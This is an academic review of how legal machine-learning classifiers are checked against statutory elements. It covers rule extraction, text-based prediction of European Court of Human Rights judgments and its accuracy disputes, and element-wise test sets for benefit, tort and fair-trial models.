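| Condition | Bench-Capon and colleagues | Johnston and Governatori | Možina and colleagues, with arguments |
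|---|---|---|---|
| Age at least 60 | Found | Found | Found |
| Age at least 65 for men | Partly found | Missed | Missed |
| Contributions | Only in rules for granting | Missed | Partly found |
| Spouse | Only in rules for granting | Found | Found |
| Absence | Only in rules for granting | Found | Found |
| Capital | Only in rules for granting | Found, with the limit supplied | Found, at £2,900 |
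| Distance | In-patients only | In-patients only, apparently mislabelled | Found, at 735 instead of 750 |
| Overall accuracy | Not reported | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The extraction produced five rules for the contributions condition instead of ten. There are 26 patterns of payment in which a claimant has paid in fewer than four of the five years, and the five rules catch 16 of them. The only error in the test involved an 84-year-old man who had not paid in years 1 and 3. If claimants who failed only on contributions were spread evenly over the 26 patterns, 38% of their claims would be granted under the rules.

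The procedure never restored the higher age limit for men. Every man in the training data who was too young by less than five years also failed another condition, so the program could refuse him without using his sex. No such man was misclassified, so the expert was never asked about one. The procedure can find a gap in the rules only if the data include a case that exposes it, whereas someone comparing the rules with the statute would immediately notice that the rules do not mention sex.

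Using the expert's reasons also has a drawback. The program starts its search from those reasons and can only add conditions to them. This is useful for building a better classifier but less so for discovering what officials actually do, because the expert may supply a condition that the officials have been ignoring.

Možina and colleagues also tested the method on data with mistakes in it. They replaced a share of the recorded outcomes with random ones and measured accuracy on correct cases:

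| Outcomes replaced | CN2 | CN2 with arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 88.7% | 92.0% |
| 40% | 83.3% | 85.0% |

The arguments helped, but the test was milder than it looks. Replacing 20% of the outcomes with random ones makes only about 10% of them wrong, because a random outcome is right half the time. The expert's arguments also stayed correct throughout. Officials' mistakes are unlikely to be random, since an official who misunderstands a condition will get the same kind of claim wrong each time.

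Wardeh, Bench-Capon and Coenen (2009) addressed such mistakes in *PADUA*. They observed that benefit offices see different claims and so develop different bad habits. For example, some lung diseases are common in former mining areas and rare elsewhere. In their system, two programs, each with one office's past cases, argue about a single claim. One proposes an association rule that supports an outcome with confidence above a set threshold. The other can reply with a more confident rule for the opposite outcome, or add a fact from the claim that brings the first rule's confidence below the threshold. They take turns until one has no permitted reply and loses.

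Adding a fact to defeat a rule is a way to search for a missing exception without using the statute. But this produces a reasoned outcome for one claim, not a list of rules that a checker could compare with the law. If both offices habitually make the same mistake, neither has the cases to challenge it.

### Too many rules, equivalent rules and prepared facts

Some simple legal conditions need a great many rules. The contributions condition can be written in one line, by adding up the paid years and requiring at least four, but a program limited to "and" and "or" needs ten rules to refuse everyone who fails it. If the statute required ten years out of twenty, the program would need 167,960. Možina and colleagues note that the law often relies on several factors, none of them necessary or sufficient alone, as when officials in Britain or Sweden decide whether a couple live together as if married.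 They suggest giving the rule learner new facts that are sums of the old ones. This works well if the developer already suspects that the law depends on a count.

Shortening the list of rules can also reduce accuracy. On a set of 125 Japanese credit applications, HeRO reached 97% accuracy with 16 rules and 90% when Johnston and Governatori limited it to eight. A checker who uses the shorter list as a substitute for a more complex model has less to read, but she may overlook conditions that the model uses.

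Rules that look different can also have the same meaning. When Johnston and Governatori made HeRO prefer refusal in a tie, it produced a second theory for the benefit, which refuses every claim unless the claimant meets the spouse, absence, age and capital conditions. If all the facts are known, this theory gives the same outcomes as the first. If the file does not record whether the claimant is married to the patient, the first theory grants the claim and the second refuses it. This difference matters in law because it determines who has to prove the marriage. A checker should therefore compare outcomes as well as wording, and include claims with missing facts.

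The most serious limit concerns how the facts are decided. Aikenhead describes a neural network that John Hobson and David Slee built for the Theft Act 1968. Its inputs included whether the accused was dishonest, whether he believed he had a legal right to the property, and whether he intended to deprive the owner permanently. Someone had to answer those questions before the network could produce a verdict. Rules extracted from it would probably resemble the statute closely, because the inputs already use the statute's terms, but they would not show how anyone had decided that a particular person was dishonest.

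Rule extraction works best where people have already translated each case into legally meaningful facts. If a model takes the text of a case as input, the extracted rules are about words, and a rule such as "convict if the text contains *mower*" has no corresponding element in the statute.

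## Predicting judgments from text and the dispute over accuracy, 2016 to 2023

A model trained on the text of judgments may receive the frequency of the word "prison" as an input, but it has no input recording whether conditions in the prison were inhuman. Because no single input represents an element of the statute, a checker cannot vary one element while holding the others fixed, as Bench-Capon did with age. Most researchers in this field have reported accuracy instead, and lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether that is enough.

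### Counting words in human rights judgments

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, trained classifiers on the court's judgments under three articles. They used 250 cases under Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, 80 under Article 6, which protects the right to a fair trial, and 254 under Article 8, which protects private and family life. The court had found a violation in half the cases under each article.

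Their program removed the part of each judgment that announces the outcome, along with very common words. It then measured the frequency of the 2,000 most common words and phrases of up to four words. It also sorted these into 30 "topics" for each article, grouping terms that tend to appear in the same cases. A support vector machine, a standard learning method, gave each frequency a weight and classified a case by adding up the results:

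score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀₀₀x₂₀₀₀ + b

Each x is the frequency of one term, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. A positive score means "violation". This formula is poorly suited to exceptions introduced by "unless", because a statutory defence defeats a charge however strong the rest of the case is, while a term with a negative weight only subtracts from the total and can be outweighed by enough other words.

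Aletras and colleagues trained separate classifiers on different parts of the judgments. Always giving the same answer would have scored 50%.

| Text used | Article 3 | Article 6 | Article 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | 67% | 81% | 71% | 73% |
| Circumstances of the case | 68% | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| Legal arguments and reasons | 56% | 68% | 62% | 62% |
| Whole judgment, without the outcome | 70% | 82% | 72% | 75% |
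| Topics | 78% | 81% | 76% | 78% |
| Topics and circumstances | 75% | 84% | 78% | 79% |

The Article 6 figures are the least certain. Each test used a tenth of the cases, only eight for Article 6, so a single case changes a test's result by 12.5 percentage points.

The top row is the most worrying for someone checking a classifier against the law. Aletras and colleagues describe the procedure section as general details, such as the applicant's name or country of origin and the course of the proceedings. Hardly any of this bears on whether a prisoner's treatment was inhuman. Yet the classifiers given only this section scored, on average, just three points below those given the circumstances of the case, so they must have relied largely on shortcuts.

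Some of the topic weights are easier to justify legally than others. Under Article 3, a topic containing "prison", "overcrowding" and "food" counted towards a violation, which makes legal sense. Under Article 6, a topic containing "court", "applicant", "January", "February" and "September" also counted towards a violation. Aletras and colleagues, who labelled the topics by hand, called this one "Enforcement of domestic judgments and reasonable time". Bench-Capon later doubted that a legal expert would have expected this list of words or that the Court would find it persuasive.

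One of the topics that counted most towards a violation of Article 8 consists of phrases such as "law democratic society", "interest national security" and "prevention disorder crime". These come from the second paragraph of Article 8, which sets out when a state may interfere with private life. The classifier therefore treated the wording of an exception as evidence that the exception did not apply. But the Court quotes this wording whichever way it decides, so its presence shows only that the exception was at issue.

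The topic with the greatest weight towards a violation of Article 3 includes the words "damage", "compensation" and "pecuniary". The Court awards compensation only after finding a violation, so these words may reflect the outcome. They may also come from compensation claims in the domestic courts, and the word list is not enough to tell which.

### Facts written by the deciding court

Aletras and colleagues wanted to predict outcomes from the documents that the parties file, but they had no access to them. They used the Court's own account of the circumstances instead, and acknowledged that the Court might have written it to fit the outcome. They argued that this problem was limited because the Court usually takes its facts from domestic courts and has to appear impartial, and because the parties seldom dispute the facts as the Court states them.

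These reasons work better against deliberate slanting than against ordinary selection. As Medvedeva and McBride (2023) point out in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, a court describes the facts that bear on the legal rules it considers relevant. It often has to decide between conflicting accounts first. Suppose that criminal courts write "she honestly believed the bicycle was hers" only when they accept the defence. A model trained on their judgments would give this phrase a large weight and appear to have learned the defence, when it had actually learned to recognise the court's conclusion. Nearly every accused person claims an honest belief, so if lawyers gave the model their clients' own statements, it might predict acquittal in nearly every case.

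Medvedeva and McBride report an experiment that shows how large the effect may be. The European Court publishes summaries of some applications before it decides them. The best model had an F1-score of 0.92 on facts taken from final judgments, but only 0.64 on these earlier summaries. (An F1-score combines the share of predicted violations that are correct with the share of actual violations that the model finds.) Some of the drop may be due to missing detail in the summaries rather than to the final judgments revealing the outcome.

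Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers that claim to predict court decisions and found that only 12 used data suitable for doing so. Those 12 report accuracies between 56% and 79%, while many of the others report more than 90%. In *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2022), Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols propose separate names for three tasks: identifying an outcome from the text of the judgment, categorising judgments by outcome, and forecasting a decision that the court has not yet made.

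Published judgments also leave out most of the people who apply to the Court. Aletras and colleagues report that in 2015 the Court delivered 891 judgments on the merits and rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications, so only about 1% got through. One of the main conditions for admission is that the applicant has tried every effective domestic remedy. Few of the judgments used to train a model involve failures on this condition, so the model can ignore it and lose almost no accuracy, much as Bench-Capon's networks ignored age.

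### Four choices behind a score

In *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices in Machine Learning* (2023), Steging, Renooij and Verheij measured how much such results depend on decisions that researchers make before training. They used 14,910 cases from the same Court and four kinds of model: a support vector machine; a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as separate evidence; a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees; and BERT, a neural network already trained on a large body of general text. BERT could process only the first 512 words or word fragments of a case.

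They first examined the choice of measure. The Court found a violation in 81.55% of the cases, so a program that always answers "violation" has an accuracy of 81.55% and an F1-score of 89.83%. Bex and Prakken (2020) make the same point about criminal courts in *The legal prediction industry*. More than 90% of criminal cases that reach a decision in court end in conviction, so anyone can predict a conviction with great accuracy without looking at the case. A program that always answers "convict" does not check any element of an offence, and all its errors are over-inclusive.

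Bex and Prakken also compare a model that predicted European Court decisions with 75% accuracy to a baseline that always predicts a violation, which would score 76%. The comparison is fair only if the test cases contained the usual share of violations. The cases that Aletras and colleagues used did not, because half were non-violations. Even with the usual share, the less accurate model may be more useful because, as Bex and Prakken note, the baseline never identifies a non-violation.

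Steging and colleagues recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes both kinds of error into account:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correctly predicted violations and non-violations. FP and FN are the numbers of false predictions of "violation" and "non-violation". A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. A model that always predicts "violation" also scores 0 by convention.

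One of their own models correctly predicted 17,601 violations and 623 non-violations, and misclassified 1,138 cases of each kind. Its accuracy was 88.9% (the paper prints 89.9%), but predicting a violation every time would have scored 91.4% on the same cases. The model's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.29.

The paper also reports that MCC and accuracy rank the four models differently on balanced data, where half the cases are violations. This difference seems to come from a printing error. In the table that compares the models, the MCC values are printed one column off, so the support vector machine's value for Article 5 appears under Article 6. Once the values are moved back, the two measures rank the models the same way for Articles 2, 3 and 6 and for all articles together. MCC is therefore most useful when one outcome is much more common than the other. Like accuracy, it cannot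 show whether a correct output rests on the right element.

The next table gives MCC values for the other three choices. The values in the last two columns are for Article 6 only and are averaged over test years from 1979 to 2022.

| Model | Procedure only | Facts only | One general model | Nine specialists | Trained on random years | Trained on earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
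| Naive Bayes | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Random forest | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| BERT | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

Steging and colleagues conclude from the first two columns that the facts are essential. The columns also confirm the earlier finding about procedure. All four models lose surprisingly little performance without an account of what happened to the applicant.

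The third choice was between one general model, which predicts whether the Court found any violation, and nine specialist models, each trained on a single article. The specialist models' combined prediction was "violation" if at least one of them predicted a violation. The general model scored higher in three of the four comparisons, but it is harder to compare with the law. No provision of the Convention sets a test for whether a state has violated "any article", so the general model's prediction does not correspond to a legal question. The specialist models at least identify the article.

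The specialists did badly partly because each also had to classify cases about articles missing from its training data. Steging and colleagues tried to correct this by adding cases from other articles, labelled as non-violations, to the training data. Three kinds of model improved. The naive Bayes specialists then predicted "violation" in 99.5% of the test cases, with an accuracy of 91.2%.

The last choice is whether to train only on cases decided before the test cases. Researchers usually divide their cases at random, so a model may learn from a 2015 judgment and then "predict" one from 2005. Training only on earlier years lowered the average score of every model except naive Bayes, though the differences were small from 2000 onwards. Bex and Prakken mention a larger drop in the model with 75% accuracy, to between 58% and 68%, when all its training cases came before the test cases.

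Steging and colleagues also varied how many past years they used, from five to 35, and found little difference in the score. They suggest that the interpretation of Article 6 remained stable enough for prediction. That may be so, but if the model relied on procedural vocabulary, its score would reflect that vocabulary and would stay steady even if the interpretation changed.

### The case for accuracy alone

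A company that is often in court can save money with a forecast slightly better than its own staff's, whatever the forecast is based on. Bex and Prakken accept this, although they criticize prediction in the courtroom. They describe a model that predicted 70% of United States Supreme Court decisions from information such as the type of case, its date and the lower court it came from. None of these is a legal reason for the outcome, but that is not a defect for someone deciding whether to settle.

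A model built to forecast judgments may need to depart from the law. If judges respond to things that the law makes irrelevant, a model that applied the law perfectly would predict their decisions less accurately. Bench-Capon pointed out that a program that predicts biased decisions accurately has to reproduce the bias. Legal researchers can use such models to discover departures from the law, such as some courts being harsher than others in comparable cases.

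Aletras and colleagues found that the circumstances of a case predicted outcomes better than the legal arguments did. They thought this gave some support to legal realism, the view that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules. They added several caveats, including that the legal rules may give no clear answer in the cases that reach an international court.

Their evidence for realism is even weaker than those caveats suggest, because facts also predict outcomes when a decision-maker applies rules strictly, as in Bench-Capon's invented data.

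The low score for the legal arguments is also doubtful. That section was missing from 162 of the 250 judgments under Article 3 and from 146 of the 254 under Article 8. Aletras and colleagues explain that this happens in inadmissible cases, which end as non-violations. But only 125 of the Article 3 judgments and 127 of the Article 8 judgments were non-violations, so the section must also have been missing from at least 37 judgments that found a violation of Article 3 and 19 that found a violation of Article 8.

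If the classifier was right half the time when it had no text, its overall scores imply that it was about 67% and 78% accurate when it had text, compared with 68% and 77% for the circumstances. The assumption is rough, because the same calculation for Article 6 gives about 100% on only 28 cases. Still, missing text may explain most of the gap in accuracy between the facts and the law.

Bex and Prakken apply the argument for accuracy to judges in a second paper, *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* They suppose that research had shown that judges make fewer mistakes when they always follow an algorithm than when they study each case. If the aim of a legal system were to minimise mistakes in the long run, they see no reason in principle for judges not to follow the algorithm. Banks already lend on this basis, aiming to limit their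 total losses even if they sometimes refuse a customer who would have repaid.

This argument requires a way to count mistakes, which means comparing outcomes with what the law requires. Agreement with past decisions is not an adequate measure, because some of those decisions were mistaken. Even someone who does not care how the model reaches its outcomes therefore needs the statutory elements to judge them.

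### The case for legal reasons

Bex and Prakken explain the opposing view by comparing judges with doctors. An algorithm that recognises skin cancer can outperform a doctor because the diagnosis can be checked with a microscope. An algorithm trained on court decisions is like one that predicts what a doctor without a microscope would say. If the doctor is wrong and the algorithm predicts that wrong diagnosis, the prediction counts as a success. A high score therefore cannot show that the predicted decisions are legally correct.

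They also describe how a stand-in might arise. Suppose a judge considers whether the accused would lose his job if sent to prison. Unemployment is more common in some districts than in others, so a model may connect the sentence with the accused's address. The model might correctly predict the sentences of two accomplices from their addresses, but no judge could tell one man that he is going to prison because he lives in the Bronx and the other that he is not because he lives on the Upper East Side of Manhattan.

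Bench-Capon objects that a model trained on past cases may reproduce the old rule just as the court is about to change it. A court that decides a new case also makes a rule for later ones, and it has to persuade other lawyers that the rule is a good one. He also thinks that an accuracy of around 80% would be unacceptable in a system that helps to apply the law, since its users would know that one case in five was wrong. McBride, in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, adds that a system's correct answer to a question that humans need legal reasoning to answer is not evidence that the system used legal reasoning.

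Both sides can be right about different uses. In forecasting, a mismatch matters only when it produces wrong forecasts, but it can do so even when overall accuracy is high. The company with hundreds of lawsuits benefits from high average accuracy, but the woman who took the wrong bicycle has only one case, and a classifier that ignores her defence will get it wrong. Medvedeva and McBride think that people without a lawyer need an explanation based on law, and that one is desirable but not essential for lawyers, who can supply their own.

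Advice to a judge is harder to classify. Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, conclude that only the legal justification for a prediction should matter to a judge. Their companion paper illustrates part of the reasoning with a man called Giovanni. If 80% of people with Italian first names are Italian, we may put the chance that he is Italian at 80%, until we learn that his surname is Dutch. A judge who has read the file always has further details of this kind, so she cannot take the model's accuracy as the probability that other judges would decide her case as predicted. The prediction may still carry some information, but nobody has a reliable way to combine it with the details of the file.

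Bex and Prakken would have the judge assess the model's explanation as she would a law journal article, by the quality of its argument. It then matters little whether the explanation is faithful to how the model reached its prediction, because the judge tests the argument herself. But she would have to ignore the prediction, which may be unrealistic. Bex and Prakken warn that judges may feel pressure to accept a predicted outcome and think less carefully, and McBride argues that such tools influence lawyers and judges even when their output is only advice.

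When a model decides cases, or judges always follow it, every wrong prediction becomes a mistake in applying the law. Accuracy no longer reveals these mistakes because, as Bex and Prakken observe, it would rise to 100% if all judges followed the predictions.

A right to an explanation does not entitle a litigant to a model that applies the statutory elements. A faithful explanation might reveal that the model relied on her address, which would satisfy a duty to explain and give her a ground for appeal. *Enabling contestation* (2026), a doctoral thesis on AI tools in courts, examines the right to an explanation under due process safeguards, data protection law and AI law in the European Union, Brazil and China. It treats the right as a means for litigants to challenge how a court has used such a tool. It also notes that opaque models are technically difficult to explain faithfully and that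 developers may invoke trade secrets. The procedural rules that require judges to justify their decisions provide a more direct basis for demanding legally relevant reasons.

### Elements, precedent and changes in the law

One could accept that a classifier's reasons matter but reject the statutory elements as the standard for judging them. The words "inhuman or degrading" do not settle whether a long prison sentence violates Article 3. Aletras and colleagues found that a topic about sentencing counted strongly against a violation, and note that this agrees with the Court's case law, in which long sentences typically do not violate the article. A checker with only the article's text might wrongly report a mismatch between the classifier and the law.

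Checking the model against settled case law as well as the statute removes this false alarm, but it does not show whether the model has learned the Court's interpretation or only the subject of the case. "Typically" allows for exceptions, whereas the topic's weight counts against every applicant whose case contains the same words. To find out which the model has learned, a checker would need cases about long prison sentences that differ on the point the Court considers decisive.

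Courts change how they interpret statutes, so the standard used to check a model needs a date. If a court overrules a precedent in 2020, a model that follows the old rule is correct under the law of 2019 but not under the law of 2021. Steging and colleagues recommend adjusting the training data when this happens. The checker should leave out cases on which courts disagree or have not yet ruled.

Including case law also risks adding to the list of elements the same habits that the check is meant to expose. If officials have refused unregistered claimants for 20 years, their decisions are as consistent as any line of precedent. But when a court states an interpretation as a reason, the losing party can challenge it and a higher court can reject it. A pattern that appears only in the outcomes has never been tested this way. A checker can therefore add the reasons courts have given to the list,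 but not every pattern that predicts their decisions.

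## Testing one element at a time, 2021 to 2023

A checker who knows the statutory elements can test whether a classifier applies each one, rather than guess from an overall score. Bench-Capon, for example, varied a claimant's age while making sure the claimant met every other condition. In 2021, Steging, Renooij and Verheij turned his tests into a general procedure. By 2023, they had tried it on the welfare benefit from his tests, on Dutch tort law and on the right to a fair trial.

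### The procedure

The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the classifier's performance on ordinary held-out cases, and continue only if it is good enough for the intended use.
2. Build an element test set for each element to be checked, in which every other element holds.
3. Run the classifier on each set and compare its outputs with the outcomes that the statute requires.
4. If it does badly on an element, retrain it on a tailored training set, in which each negative case fails on a single element, and repeat the tests.

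Steging and colleagues compare this to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program by giving it inputs whose correct outputs they already know. The tests need only the classifier's outputs, so they work on any kind of model.

The 2021 papers do not specify how to build the test sets, but the theft provision, (O or P) and V and I and not R, illustrates the work involved. To test the element "O or P", the checker sets the value at £120, the intention at yes and the belief in a right at no. She then writes a case for each of the four combinations of ownership and possession. Three are thefts. The fourth is not, because nobody else owns or possesses the thing. A model that wrongly requires both ownership and possession gets two of the four cases wrong.

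A model that ignores this element and always outputs "theft" gets three of the four right. A score of 75% on this set is therefore no evidence that the model has learned the element. Every element test set has such a baseline, which differs by element.

The checker should also satisfy the other elements in more than one way. If she tests the defence only on goods that another person owns, she will miss a model that fails to apply the defence when the other person possesses the goods without owning them.

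### The welfare benefit again

Steging and colleagues rebuilt the three 1993 networks with modern software and trained each one 50 times, generating new data each time. They used the original 2,400 training cases and then 50,000, in case the 1993 networks had been given too little data. They built element test sets for age and distance, the two conditions the 1993 networks had ignored. The table gives the average accuracy of the network with one hidden layer.

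| Test set | Always "eligible" | 2,400 ordinary cases | 2,400 tailored cases | 50,000 ordinary cases | 50,000 tailored cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims | 50% | 98.97% | 96.13% | 99.80% | 99.64% |
| Claims that fail only once | 50% | 72.39% | 90.51% | 80.98% | 98.53% |
| Age | 42.5% | 52.14% | 86.40% | 60.22% | 98.51% |
| Distance | 50% | 50.05% | 85.77% | 64.44% | 97.17% |

With 2,400 ordinary cases, the network learned nothing about distance and very little about age. Twenty times as much data brought its accuracy on ordinary claims to 99.8%, but the three networks still scored only 60% to 65% on age and 64% to 67% on distance. A rule that accepted everyone aged 25 or over would score 62.5% on the age test. Tailored training made far more difference than extra data. Steging and colleagues report in a summary of the experiment that it raised the average age score across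 all three networks from 63.24% to 97.66%, while average accuracy on ordinary claims fell from 99.79% to 99.29%.

Even a perfect score on the age test would leave some doubt about whether the network had learned the correct threshold, because the ages go up in steps of five. A network that accepted men from the age of 61 would pass, since the test includes men of 60 and 65 but none in between. Checking a threshold precisely requires cases immediately on either side of it.

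A bachelor's thesis supervised by Steging extended the tests to all six conditions. Rijsbosch, in *Responsible AI*, trained the same kinds of network and obtained these scores with one hidden layer:

| Condition tested | Ordinary training | Tailored training |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 59.2% | 85.7% |
| Contributions | 76.9% | 92.8% |
| Spouse | 84.5% | 96.1% |
| Absence | 85.2% | 96.1% |
| Capital | 78.8% | 88.3% |
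| Distance | 50.5% | 86.1% |

The 1993 experiment left open why Bench-Capon's networks did even worse on single-failure claims than two missing conditions would explain, and these figures suggest an answer. Rijsbosch's network scored 98.6% on ordinary claims but had not fully learned any of the six conditions. It sometimes accepted a claimant who was not married to the patient if the claim met every other condition.

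A network can do this and still score so well if it adds up failed conditions as evidence. For example, it might refuse a claim only when at least two conditions fail. On the value ranges published in 2021, fewer than 1% of the ineligible claimants in the ordinary data fail exactly one condition, so this rule would be about 99.6% accurate on ordinary claims. It would also grant every claim that failed only one condition. None of the papers includes this calculation, and the real networks did not follow such a simple rule, but it shows how little accuracy a model can lose on the ordinary data by counting failed conditions instead of requiring every condition to be met.

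The same reasoning explains why the two difficult conditions became easy in a simplified version of the benefit. When Steging and colleagues removed the noise facts and the other four conditions, networks trained on ordinary data scored above 98% on both element test sets. With the same value ranges but only two conditions, roughly 44% of ineligible claimants fail just one, so the training data contain thousands of cases that age or distance alone decides. When Rijsbosch removed all 52 noise facts but kept the six conditions, accuracy on single-failure claims rose only to about 85%. Using larger layers instead raised it to about 80%, and networks with more layers did not converge.

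Rijsbosch then repeated the tests on a simplified version of the Dutch childcare benefit. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly pursued thousands of families for fraud over this benefit, using a self-learning model to pick out risky applications, and the scandal led the cabinet to resign. The authority's model was unavailable, so Rijsbosch wrote six conditions based on the published rules, added 85 irrelevant facts and generated 28,000 training cases. The best network was 98.6% accurate overall. It scored 98% on two simple yes-or-no conditions, but 63% on Dutch nationality or a residence permit and 69% on the requirements for daycare hours and the hourly rate. Tailored training raised those two scores to 91% and 95%, while overall accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

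Retraining reduced accuracy on ordinary claims more when data were scarce. With 2,400 cases, the tailored set lowered it from 98.97% to 96.13%. Steging and colleagues do not say which claims the retrained network got wrong. Claims that fail on four conditions should be the easiest to refuse, so most of the new errors were probably refusals of people entitled to the benefit. If they all were, the retrained network refused almost 8% of eligible claimants, compared with at most 2% before. A checker should therefore count wrongful refusals separately after retraining. With 50,000 tailored cases, the same calculation gives less than 1%.

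### Dutch tort law

The welfare benefit is an invention, so Steging and colleagues also tested the procedure on a real provision. Articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch Civil Code set out when someone must pay for damage caused by an unlawful act. In *Formalizing Arguments, Rules and Cases*, Verheij (2017) had already expressed these articles in logic. Ten yes-or-no facts make up five elements:

| Element | When it is met |
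|---|---|
| Damage | The other person suffered damage |
| Causation | The act caused the damage |
| Imputability | The act was the person's fault, or he is answerable for it by law or common opinion |
| Unlawfulness | The act broke an unwritten rule of proper conduct, or it violated a right or a statutory duty without justification |
| Purpose | If the act breached a statutory duty, that duty was meant to prevent this kind of damage |

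Verheij illustrates two of the less obvious elements. In a 1983 case, a driver swerved to avoid a roe deer and hit an oncoming car. The Dutch Supreme Court found him not at fault but still held him liable, because the act could be imputed to him by common opinion. Under the purpose element, a dentist cannot recover damages from an unlicensed competitor for lost income, because licensing rules protect patients rather than other dentists.

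Ten yes-or-no facts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases, and a duty to pay exists in 112 of them. A program can therefore calculate exactly how much accuracy a model would lose if it ignored one element and applied the other four perfectly. The published papers do not include this calculation.

| Element ignored | Cases decided wrongly | Agreement with the statute | Score on the test set for that element |
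|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | 112 | 89.1% | 50.0% |
| Causation | 112 | 89.1% | 50.0% |
| Unlawfulness | 56 | 94.5% | 66.7% |
| Purpose | 42 | 95.9% | 72.7% |
| Imputability | 16 | 98.4% | 87.5% |

Ignoring imputability reduces overall accuracy the least of any element. A model that ignores it still agrees with the statute in 1,008 of the 1,024 cases. Imputability can be met in three ways, so it fails in only one of the eight combinations of its facts. This also makes its test set lenient. The person must pay in 112 of the 128 test cases, so a model that always predicts that the person must pay scores 87.5%, the highest such baseline among the elements' test sets.

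The experiment covered imputability and unlawfulness. Networks trained on 5,000 cases, which included all 1,024 possible ones, scored 99.5% or more on every test. Steging and colleagues point out that a developer who had every possible case could use a lookup table instead, so they also trained the networks on 500 cases, half of them with a duty to pay. The last row of the next table is calculated and does not appear in the paper.

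| Model | Ordinary cases | All 1,024 cases | Unlawfulness | Imputability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 98.45% | 97.24% | 92.80% | 91.22% |
| Two hidden layers | 99.03% | 98.27% | 95.71% | 94.38% |
| Three hidden layers | 98.23% | 96.83% | 92.96% | 91.45% |
| Ignores imputability, otherwise perfect | 99.1% | 98.4% | 100% | 87.5% |

Someone choosing by accuracy on ordinary cases would prefer the model that makes blameless people pay.

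The two 2021 papers swap the names of two conditions in their text, which could mislead anyone who rebuilds the tests. They call the condition about fault, law and common opinion "unlawfulness", and the condition about rights, duties and proper conduct "imputability". The statute and Verheij's earlier paper use the names the other way round, and a later description of the data by Steging and colleagues repeats the mistake. The sizes of the test sets show which condition each set tests. The three facts about fault, law and common opinion have eight combinations, and there are 16 ways to satisfy the other elements, which makes 128 cases, the reported size of the imputability set. The unlawfulness set has 168 cases, which also fits the statute. The results are therefore reported under the right names, and only the formulas are mislabelled.

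A second discrepancy affects the main finding. For the network with three hidden layers, Steging and colleagues report an average output of 0.875 on cases that are not imputable, where the correct output is 0. They take this to mean that the network wrongly imposed a duty to pay in 87.5% of those cases, and conclude that it "largely ignored the concept of imputability". But that would be 14 errors in the 16 non-imputable cases, and 14 errors in all 128 cases would make the network 89.1% accurate, below the 91% to 94% they report. The output for unlawfulness does not match the reported accuracy either. They give 0.018 for lawful acts, or one error in 56, which implies an accuracy of 99.4% instead of the reported 92.96%. Both outputs are close to simple fractions (14/16 and 1/56), so they may come from a single network rather than from the average of 50.

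The accuracy figures allow a better estimate. If all the errors were wrongly imposed duties to pay, as the reported outputs suggest, the three networks accepted 45% to 70% of the non-imputable cases but only 13% to 22% of the lawful ones. The description "largely ignored" is too strong for the best network and about right for the other two.

The make-up of the 500 training cases helps to explain the difference. Steging and colleagues say that the cases covered 35.35% of the 1,024 possibilities, which is 362 cases. The training set therefore seems to have contained all 112 possible cases with a duty to pay and 250 different cases without one, since these add up to exactly 362. If so, the networks' perfect record on the positive test cases means little, because they had already seen all of them. They would also have seen only about four of the 16 cases decided by imputability alone. Two of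 the networks misclassified about 11 of the 16, nearly as many as they had not seen, so they may have done little more than memorise the others. For unlawfulness, they would not have seen about 41 of the 56 decisive cases in training but misclassified only about 12, so they had learned something that carried over to new cases.

### The right to a fair trial

Both earlier experiments used clean data, whereas real legal datasets are often small and contain mistakes and gaps. Steging, Renooij and Verheij tested whether the procedure still works under those conditions in *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023). They used a model of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights that legal experts had helped to build. The model is a tree of yes-or-no questions, with 32 factual questions, called factors, at the bottom. The answers settle 14 intermediate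 questions and then five issues, and there is a violation only if the answer to all five is yes. The cases are artificial, because finding the factors in a real judgment takes expert annotation.

Each non-violation in the ordinary training data fails on at least one issue, and usually on several, while each one in the tailored data fails on exactly one. Both sets contain 5,000 cases, half of them violations. The scores below are Matthews correlations, averaged over 100 runs and multiplied by 100, so a perfect model scores 100.

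| Test set | Ordinary training | Tailored training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 99.49 | 99.90 |
| Issue 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Issue 2 | 99.80 | 100.0 |
| Issue 3 | 93.09 | 98.34 |
| Issue 4 | 99.99 | 100.0 |
| Issue 5 | 94.94 | 99.08 |

Issue 2 holds only if three factors are all true. If each has an even chance of being true, a model that always predicts "no violation" would be 87.5% accurate on that test set, but its Matthews correlation would be 0.

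Steging and colleagues attribute the lower scores on issues 3 and 5 to complexity. Issue 1 depends on one factor and issues 2 and 4 on three each, which leaves 25 factors for issues 3 and 5. A shortage of decisive cases cannot fully explain the lower scores. If each factor has an even chance, fewer than 1% of the non-violations in the ordinary training data are decided by issue 1 alone. The network still learned that issue perfectly, so a rule with one factor seems to need very few examples.

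The mismatches were also much smaller than for the welfare benefit. These networks had learned every issue fairly well before any retraining, from data without numbers or irrelevant facts. High accuracy was a much better guide to the decision logic here than in the other two experiments. Tailored training also improved the score on ordinary cases instead of lowering it.

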